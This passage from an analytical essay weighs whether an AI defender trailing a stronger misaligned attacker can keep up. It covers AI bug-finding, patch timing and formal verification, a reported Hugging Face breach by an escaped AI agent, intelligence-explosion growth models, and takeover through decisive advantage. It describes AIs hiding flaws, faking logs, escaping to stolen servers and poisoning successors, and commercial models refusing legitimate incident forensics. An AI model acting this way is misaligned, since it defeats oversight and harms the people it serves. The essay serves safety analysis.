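These results are compatible. Weaker models can often recognise a flaw when shown where to look, but they are much worse at locating one on their own. A defender could partly make up for this by showing the model every function in turn. Fort argues that many adequate models searching everywhere would find more bugs than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

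The trouble is that models also raise false alarms. After a reader's criticism, AISLE showed six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code three times each. Only one gave the right answer every time, and three reported a flaw in every run. If a model wrongly flagged only 1% of the functions in a program that has 100,000, engineers would face about 1,000 false alarms.

Defenders can filter out most mistaken bug reports automatically. Mozilla's harness makes the model write a test that triggers the reported bug, so a mistaken report fails without taking up an engineer's time. Checking a report this way takes much less skill than finding the bug, which helps a weaker defender. The filter can't help with flaws the model misses.

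Using several models may help with those. In Semgrep's tests, Opus 4.6 did fairly well on the FreeBSD file and failed completely on the OpenBSD one, while the open model Qwen 3.6-plus did the reverse. If five models each found 70% of flaws independently, together they would find 99.8%. But if one flaw in ten was too subtle for any model the defender could use, adding models would never raise the total above 90%. The most important unknown for a weaker defender is how many flaws are that subtle, and tests on two well-known bugs can't settle it.

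Some evidence suggests that a good system can compete with a better model. AISLE says that it and Anthropic each received credit for three publicly listed flaws in the same FreeBSD release cycle. But AISLE chose that comparison, and six flaws is a tiny sample. The Decoder notes that AISLE's report leaves open whether Mythos is better at turning flaws into working attacks. Defenders need that skill less often, because they can fix a bug without proving how much damage it could do.

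### Between the fix and the update

A fix protects people only after they install it. Once it is released, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months for this reason, but it can't hide the changed code.

A software fix can show attackers how to target users who haven't updated, and AI makes this problem worse. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, can work out from a Firefox fix how to attack older versions. In the RAND data, skilled people took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working attack. If half of the remaining users update every three days, 0.6% of users would still be exposed after 22 days, compared with 79% if an AI needed one day to build the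 attack.

An attacker can benefit from slow updates without being better than the defender at finding flaws, because the defender has already found them. The obvious response is faster updates, and Firefox moved to a quicker release cycle in September 2026. If half of the users still exposed updated in each six-hour period, the share exposed after one day would fall from 79% to about 6%. This wouldn't require a better defender AI, but it would be hard to arrange for hospital equipment or power stations, whose operators need to test updates first.

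Engineers' time is another limit. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's project. Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* (2026), reports that some technology executives expected to reassign thousands of engineers for months to similar work. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that everyone else depends on, and many of them have neither access to the best models nor time to deal with the flaws those models would find. In the thousand-flaw model, a defender that can find 95% of the flaws but fix only half of the total does no better than one that finds half and fixes them all.

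### Early access and other home advantages

A defender has several advantages over an attacker of equal ability. It can often read source code that the attacker can't, although this doesn't apply to open-source programs like Firefox. It can search new code for flaws before releasing it, so many never reach the public. It can also redesign a program to make its flaws harder to exploit, as Mozilla did.

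Defenders have another advantage when AI companies give them their strongest models first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos to a group of technology companies so they could find and fix flaws in critical software. According to Fort, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. OpenAI's Daybreak programme aims to give defenders access to OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions on security work.

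The lead didn't last long. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, reported on 13 May that AISI had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos. That was about five weeks after the Glasswing announcement, although some partners had started earlier. The lead was long enough for Mozilla to release hundreds of fixes, but probably far too short for a volunteer who had never used such a model.

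Early access works only while the defender's model is ahead, but some of its benefits last longer. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the defender uses its lead to fix 99% of them. If the attacker later becomes able to find 99.9%, including all those the defender found, it will find nine that are still unfixed. If the defender had fixed only 95%, the attacker would find 49, though nine may be just as bad if the attacker needs only one. The harness also remains useful after the lead ends, since Mozilla says it can easily replace the model inside it.

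If the strongest model is itself a misaligned superintelligence, giving defenders early access to it means asking the attacker to inspect their software. It could report 990 flaws and hide ten others. The defenders would have to search again with weaker models they trusted, and the attacker would presumably have hidden flaws that those models couldn't find. Early access therefore protects people much better against criminals and rival states using last year's models than against the newest model itself.

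### Proofs that a program is correct

With formal verification, a defender doesn't have to be better than the attacker at finding flaws. Engineers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a program must and must not do, then prove that the code always obeys it. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. If the proof is valid and its assumptions are true, the code has no violations of the specification for an attacker to find, however capable the attacker is.

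As with an interactive proof, the checker doesn't have to be as clever as whoever wrote the proof, so a defender could accept proofs from a more capable AI that it didn't trust. Unlike an interactive proof, an ordinary proof requires no conversation or random numbers. The remaining danger is a bug in the checker, which is why its designers keep it small. Running two checkers written by different people would reduce the risk further.

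The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including tool development. At the same ratio, a browser with 20 million lines of code would need a proof more than 400 million lines long.

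Engineers can benefit from verifying only part of a system. In a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, they put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of the part of its computer that handled the camera. The hackers could not break out of that part and interfere with the flight controls. In the program with a thousand flaws, verifying a random half of the code would only reduce the number remaining from 40 to 20. Verifying the barrier between the program's parts could help much more, because an attacker could not then use a flaw in one part to reach the others.

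AI could greatly reduce the work of producing such proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools do much of the proving automatically, 44% in Verus, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs were short, so the results don't show that AI could verify something as large as a browser.

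In a larger test in early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on the programming language Lean, had Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Kiran Gopinathan then attacked the result with AI-assisted testing. He found no memory errors in the verified code, but he found one in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to crash an unverified part of the program.

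Those two bugs illustrate why a proof doesn't make a whole system safe. A proof covers only specific code and assumes everything beneath that code works. The original seL4 proof assumed the hardware behaved correctly and did not rule out information leaks through timing. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could leak secrets even from programs with no bugs.

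The specification can also be wrong. If it says only that a sorting program must return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The proof checker won't detect that the specification should also require the program to keep every item, so someone has to notice the omission. In VERINA, a 2025 set of tests by Zhe Ye and colleagues, the best model wrote sound and complete specifications only about half the time.

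A defender can safely accept a proof from an AI it distrusts, but it shouldn't accept the specification from the same AI. It is feasible to write a specification for a compression program, but defining mathematically what makes an operating system harmless is as hard as defining what makes a vaccine harmless. A proof also offers no protection if an administrator gives the attacker a password. With verification, a defender can be almost any distance behind the attacker and still protect the parts of a system that people can describe exactly, but the attacker can concentrate on the other parts.

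### The attack on Hugging Face

These searches all took place before an attack, but AI also defended Hugging Face during and after a break-in in July 2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the attack. Criminals had used AI for separate tasks such as writing fraudulent emails, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) explains, but here AI agents carried out the whole operation.

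Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents spread through several groups of internal machines over a weekend, taking passwords and other credentials and gaining access to some internal datasets. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort important warnings from everyday noise, connected several warnings and raised the alarm. Hugging Face then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or published software.

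Hugging Face had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents reconstructed the sequence of events and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because their safety rules couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It then used the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

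GLM-5.2 was good enough to help investigate an attack by a leading company's agents, even though it lagged by four to seven months in AISI's hacking tests. The refusals also show that even the most capable model can't help a defender that isn't allowed to use it. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

But this is weak evidence that a trailing defender can beat a stronger attacker. Understanding an attack from a detailed log is easier than planning one, and a superintelligence might delete the log or fill it with convincing false entries. The attack also may not have been especially original. The security company Elastic says its existing detection rules watch for the kinds of behaviour involved, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. If Elastic is right, the agents' main advantage was speed, which defenders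 with AI can match more easily than they can counter methods they have never seen.

Also, the case is on record because somebody noticed it. Attacks that no defender detects don't appear in any comparison of attackers and defenders, so publicly known incidents make detection look easier than it is.

Hugging Face discovered the intruders after they had stolen credentials, but it could still recover by replacing the credentials and rebuilding the machines. The company has since arranged for serious warnings to reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses would need to stop an intruder before the first irreversible step, so a monitoring system that takes a weekend to notice an attack would be of little use there.

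## Whether the gap widens or closes when both sides improve themselves

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, neither side had time to become much more capable before the weekend was over. In a conflict that lasted months, both sides could use AI to build better AI. A defender that began slightly behind might then catch up, or it might fall so far behind that its preparations would be useless.

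### One growth law, three outcomes

Let C be one side's capability, and suppose it grows at this rate:

dC/dt = C^b

The exponent b measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. A system twice as capable as another improves 2^b times as fast, which is 1.4 times if b is 0.5, 2 times if b is 1 and 4 times if b is 2. The units of time and capability in this table are arbitrary.

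| b | Attacker and defender at the start | Attacker and defender later | Ratio at the start | Ratio later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 36 and 32.6, at t = 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 22,026 and 11,013, at t = 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 0.9 | 100 and 8.3, at t = 0.99 | 1.1 | 12 |

When b is 0.5, capability after time t is (√C₀ + t/2)², where C₀ is the starting level. The defender almost catches up in relative terms, although the difference between the two sides grows from 0.5 to 3.4. When b is 1, both sides grow exponentially, so the ratio between them stays at 2 while the difference grows from 0.5 to about 11,000.

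When b is 2, capability at time t is 1/(1/C₀ − t), where C₀ is the starting capability. If the attacker starts at 1 and the defender starts 10% behind, at 0.9, the formula goes to infinity at t = 1 for the attacker and at about t = 1.11 for the defender. No real system would reach infinity, but the formula could still describe part of its growth. At t = 0.99, the defender has about a twelfth of the attacker's capability.

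In all three cases, the defender reaches each point on the attacker's path a fixed time after the attacker does. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. So if open-weight models stay about four months behind closed ones, we can't infer anything about b from that lag.

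### Where the exponent comes from

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how economists' models of research lead to a law like this. Suppose that C is the efficiency of an AI's software, so that doubling C lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then:

b = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, b is 1.3 and the growth rate keeps rising. If β is 0.9 instead, b is 0.7 and the growth rate falls.

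Progress therefore accelerates if λ/β is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an Epoch AI article by Ho and Whitfill whose central estimates of this ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed that high once AI did all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, but they call the evidence preliminary. Evidence from other industries is less favourable to acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, stable growth has required ever more research effort.

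The value of b also depends on how we measure capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points. This means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially, so b is 0 if we measure Elo and 1 if we measure odds. The lag in time is the same on both scales, but we can't tell from it how dangerous the gap is.

### The same lag at a faster pace

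If capability now doubles every four months, we can convert a lag into a ratio as before and see what happens when both sides progress faster.

| Pace of progress | Attacker's advantage over a defender one month behind | Four months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.2 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| Three times today's | 1.7 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| Ten times today's | 5.7 times | 1,024 times | About 33,000 times |

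If people could survive an attacker at most twice as capable as their defender, the defender could lag by four months at today's pace of improvement, but by only 12 days at ten times that pace.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates that, once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are partly judgement, but if they are roughly right, the middle row of the table is more likely than not and the bottom row is a serious possibility.

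Other forecasters gave lower odds to a somewhat different event. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR survey that asked whether growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave it 8%. The survey question had a deadline and did not assume full automation, so both sets of forecasts could be reasonable.

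### Steps and ceilings

AI systems improve through a feedback loop, and Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time". He proves that if this time can't fall towards zero, capability can't become infinite by any fixed date, however much each generation improves on the last.

A minimum generation time can help a lagging defender a lot at first. Suppose b is 2 and each side improves in steps of 0.1 time units, adding 0.1 × C² each time. After ten steps, the attacker is at 6.1 and the defender at 4.0, a ratio of only 1.5. After five more steps, the ratio is 68. The minimum generation time therefore gives the defender a delay, and whether the delay is long enough depends on how the defender uses it.

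Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If an attacker had to train each successor from scratch, a defender six months behind would be about two generations behind. But improving an existing model after its main training takes less time, and more efficient methods could shorten the main training itself.

Ord expects that in an intelligence explosion, if one happens, progress would speed up as AI replaces human researchers, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. If the defender stayed a constant number of months behind, the ratio of the attacker's capability to the defender's would rise in the first phase, stay high in the second and fall back towards 1 in the third. A defender that survived the dangerous middle period might therefore catch up without improving faster than the attacker did at the same level of capability.

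The defender would catch up only if both sides leveled off at the same capability. Ord points out that a system could level off well below the limits of intelligence because of its chips, its training data or its basic type of algorithm. An attacker that found a better type of algorithm could stay ahead permanently.

The middle period could also be long enough for the attacker to win. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching practical limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. On the LessWrong copy, a co-author calls these estimates especially speculative and accepts that the true range could be much wider.

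### Unequal computing power

So far both sides have followed the same growth law, but a side with more computing power can run more AI researchers. In Ord's version of the model, having K times as much computing power multiplies a side's rate of improvement by K^λ.

If the defender has ten times the attacker's computing power and λ is 0.5, the defender improves about 3.2 times as fast as the attacker does at the same level of capability. If b is 1 and the defender doubles its capability every four months, the attacker takes nearly 13 months to double its own. A defender that starts with half the attacker's capability then catches up in about six months.

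If b is 2, the same advantage in computing power lets the defender catch up only if it starts with more than about 32% of the attacker's capability. If it starts with 30%, the attacker reaches runaway growth first. If b is 1 or less, a defender with more computing power always catches up if it survives long enough.

The calculation also assumes that enough copies of a less capable AI can do the work of a more capable one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the standard model makes this assumption, and replaces that model with one in which research consists of separate tasks. If some necessary tasks were beyond the defender, even a million copies could not complete them, and its computing power would be much less useful than the formula implies.

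### Copying, theft and sabotage

The law also leaves out what the weaker side can learn from the leader. A developer can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or copy methods that the leader has published. Suppose b is 1, so that the two sides' own research leaves the relative gap unchanged, and copying closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month. A defender that starts with half the attacker's capability would have about 86% of it after a year.

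Developers of open-weight models can query the leading closed models and read about some of their methods. A defender would get much less of this help from a hidden attacker, which would publish nothing and answer no questions. The shrinking lag of open models in AISI's hacking tests is therefore poor evidence that a defender would catch up. The attacker could also read the defender's published research and perhaps steal its model. Even if people captured the attacker's software, they could hardly trust a defender trained to imitate it.

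Either side can also sabotage the other. When b is 2, if the defender stops the attacker's progress for 0.2 time units near the start, then at t = 0.99 the attacker is at 4.8 and the defender is at 8.3. If the attacker instead stops the defender for 0.05 units, its lead grows from 12 times to 17. Because growth is so rapid, an early delay greatly helps whoever causes it. This could favour a hidden attacker, because it would know where a public defender's data centres were.

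### The attacker's own alignment problem

A misaligned AI that builds a more capable successor has much the same problem its human developers had, since the successor might not share its goals. If it takes this risk seriously, it may have to slow down or spend part of its research effort on alignment. The defender has to do the same because of the alignment tax.

Suppose b is 1 and each side doubles its capability every four months. The defender then loses ground only if it gives up more of its progress for alignment than the attacker does. If both give up a third, they double every six months and the ratio between them doesn't change. If only the defender gives up a third and the two start level, the attacker will be twice as capable after a year.

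It is hard to say which side would be slowed more by making sure its successors keep its goals. The attacker could test many copies of itself and would not need anyone's approval. It might also risk using an untested successor if it expected to be found soon. But it may care about details of its goals that are hard to pass on.

The attacker could also avoid the problem for a while by making changes that seem unlikely to affect its goals, such as writing better software around its existing model or making that model run on less compute. Ord distinguishes an efficiency explosion, which produces more AI labour, from an intelligence explosion. A defender with many more computers could compete better against an attacker that gains only in efficiency.

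Faster research could turn the defender into a second attacker. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" their successors if people stopped overseeing AI research properly. Developers rushing to catch up might hand more of that research to an AI whose goals they had not checked.

### How large a lead gives lasting dominance

*Decisive strategic advantage*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, defines the term as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The entry notes that this depends on the opposition, because technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A better defender therefore raises the capability an attacker needs.

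The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that whether the gap widens or closes depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish it before any other starts, so even a lead of a few months could be decisive. If it takes decades, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time. He thought either outcome was possible for anything in between.

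Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could dominate the world even if the transition to advanced AI were gradual. Others thought a gradual transition would prevent this, because rivals would be only slightly behind the leader and would form coalitions against it. Kokotajlo reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution, so if progress with AI were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Leads that long are fairly common, so one project might well have one and keep it.

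He later found that in the last step he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year, the rival is three years behind. If the rival gains 1,000 a year instead, the same 300-idea gap puts it less than four months behind. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need to keep 3,000 ideas to itself.

This matters most when both sides get most of their ideas from the same public sources. In Kokotajlo's motorway comparison, those shared ideas are a strong wind that pushes both cars and greatly shrinks the first car's lead in seconds. He concluded that his original argument was wrong and that widely shared progress works against domination.

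His correction helps a defender only to the extent that progress is shared. A misaligned AI that did most of the important research in secret would be more like the first of two identical cars. Kokotajlo still thought that a company that began a transition of several years with 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

A commenter on the review asked whether domination depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo thought it might. If so, a defender could narrow the time lag and still be in more danger. For example, if the lag fell from six months to two while progress became ten times as fast, the defender would trail by more than three times as much progress.

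Another commenter suggested that controlling more than half of the world's economic output would surely be enough to dominate by force, which gives an upper limit on the advantage needed. The lower limit is much harder to estimate, because an attacker might persuade or deceive people instead of fighting them. Paul Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but thought this less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over a government from within, probably after its own AIs had taken over the company.

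### What AI companies have measured

AI already does a growing share of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, based on ratings by its own models, that AI did 1% of the company's research and development without close human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the typical OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in June to about $600 in late August.

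Both figures measure how much companies use AI, and that use could rise without making research much faster. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities, for example, has risen at a steady rate since September 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that, if human staff and computing power stop growing, the feedback can keep progress accelerating only if each extra point on Epoch's index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the 15% threshold would have required them to become about nine times as productive.

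Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' labour is only one part of research. For both reasons, the present feedback looks even weaker. But an average over 16 points can obscure a recent rise, and they think the effect of each point is increasing.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that λ/β is 1. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%, and 8% is below the 9% estimate. The two sets of figures come from different data, so the comparison shows only how easily the conclusion could change. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the Cunningham paper's co-authors describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

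Direct tests suggest that AI agents still struggle to extend the best human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a project in which people compete to train a small language model quickly. Over 82 improvements, they made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour per further 1% gain, though it stressed that this was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for a gain of about 4% at the human rate, but the models made only small contributions.

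*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to apple-picking robots that can reach only the low-hanging fruit. They could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power for one process to almost nothing but can't improve the other, training still needs about half as much as before. A defender could catch up after an attacker's burst by making the same improvements later, unless the attacker had already used its temporary lead.

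Defenders can't safely wait for a visible acceleration before they respond. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can begin to amplify one another before overall progress looks any faster, so a steady trend in capability is only weak evidence that a runaway hasn't started. Rapid progress can also happen without this amplification, for instance when researchers are more productive for other reasons.

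### An escaped system with little hardware

Evidence from companies applies most directly to a misaligned AI that is still inside one, because it would benefit from the company's chips, data and staff. An AI that had escaped to a few stolen servers would have far fewer resources. If λ is 0.5 and b is 1, a system with a thousandth of a company's computing power would improve about 32 times as slowly. If the company's AI doubled its capability in four months, the escaped AI would take more than ten years to do the same.

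Even excellent algorithms might not help an escaped AI much if it has little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power available for training. A company with a T of 100 could reach a capability of 10,000, but an escaped AI with a T of 10 could never get past 100, however good its algorithms were. They cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better algorithms made the main stage of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale.

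That pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies with growing data centres have had little reason to look for methods suited to small ones. An escaped AI would have a strong reason to look for such methods, and nobody knows how many exist.

An escaped AI would also have difficulty running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that a shortage of computing power holds back research only if researchers' thinking can't easily replace it. The evidence on whether it can is mixed. An AI that could learn as much from ten small experiments as a company learns from one huge run would lose much less by escaping.

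Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of these researchers. A thousandth of those computers could still run the equivalent of thousands, about as many as such a company employs now. Running them would leave almost no hardware for experiments, but they could plan, write software and look for more computers to steal.

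*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving software, improving chip technology or producing more chips. An AI in hiding could improve its software but could hardly run a chip factory in secret. The defenders could use all three loops, although new chips and factories take years.

Company figures could also underestimate how fast an escaped AI would improve itself. Companies review their models' work, comply with regulations and sometimes pause training. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI that ignored such limits might get more out of each computer. It might also be much better at research than any model the companies have measured.

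A shortage of hardware seems likely to slow an escaped AI considerably, which would give a less capable defender with large data centres time to catch up. The defender would lose much of that time if the escaped AI could rent computers through a front company.
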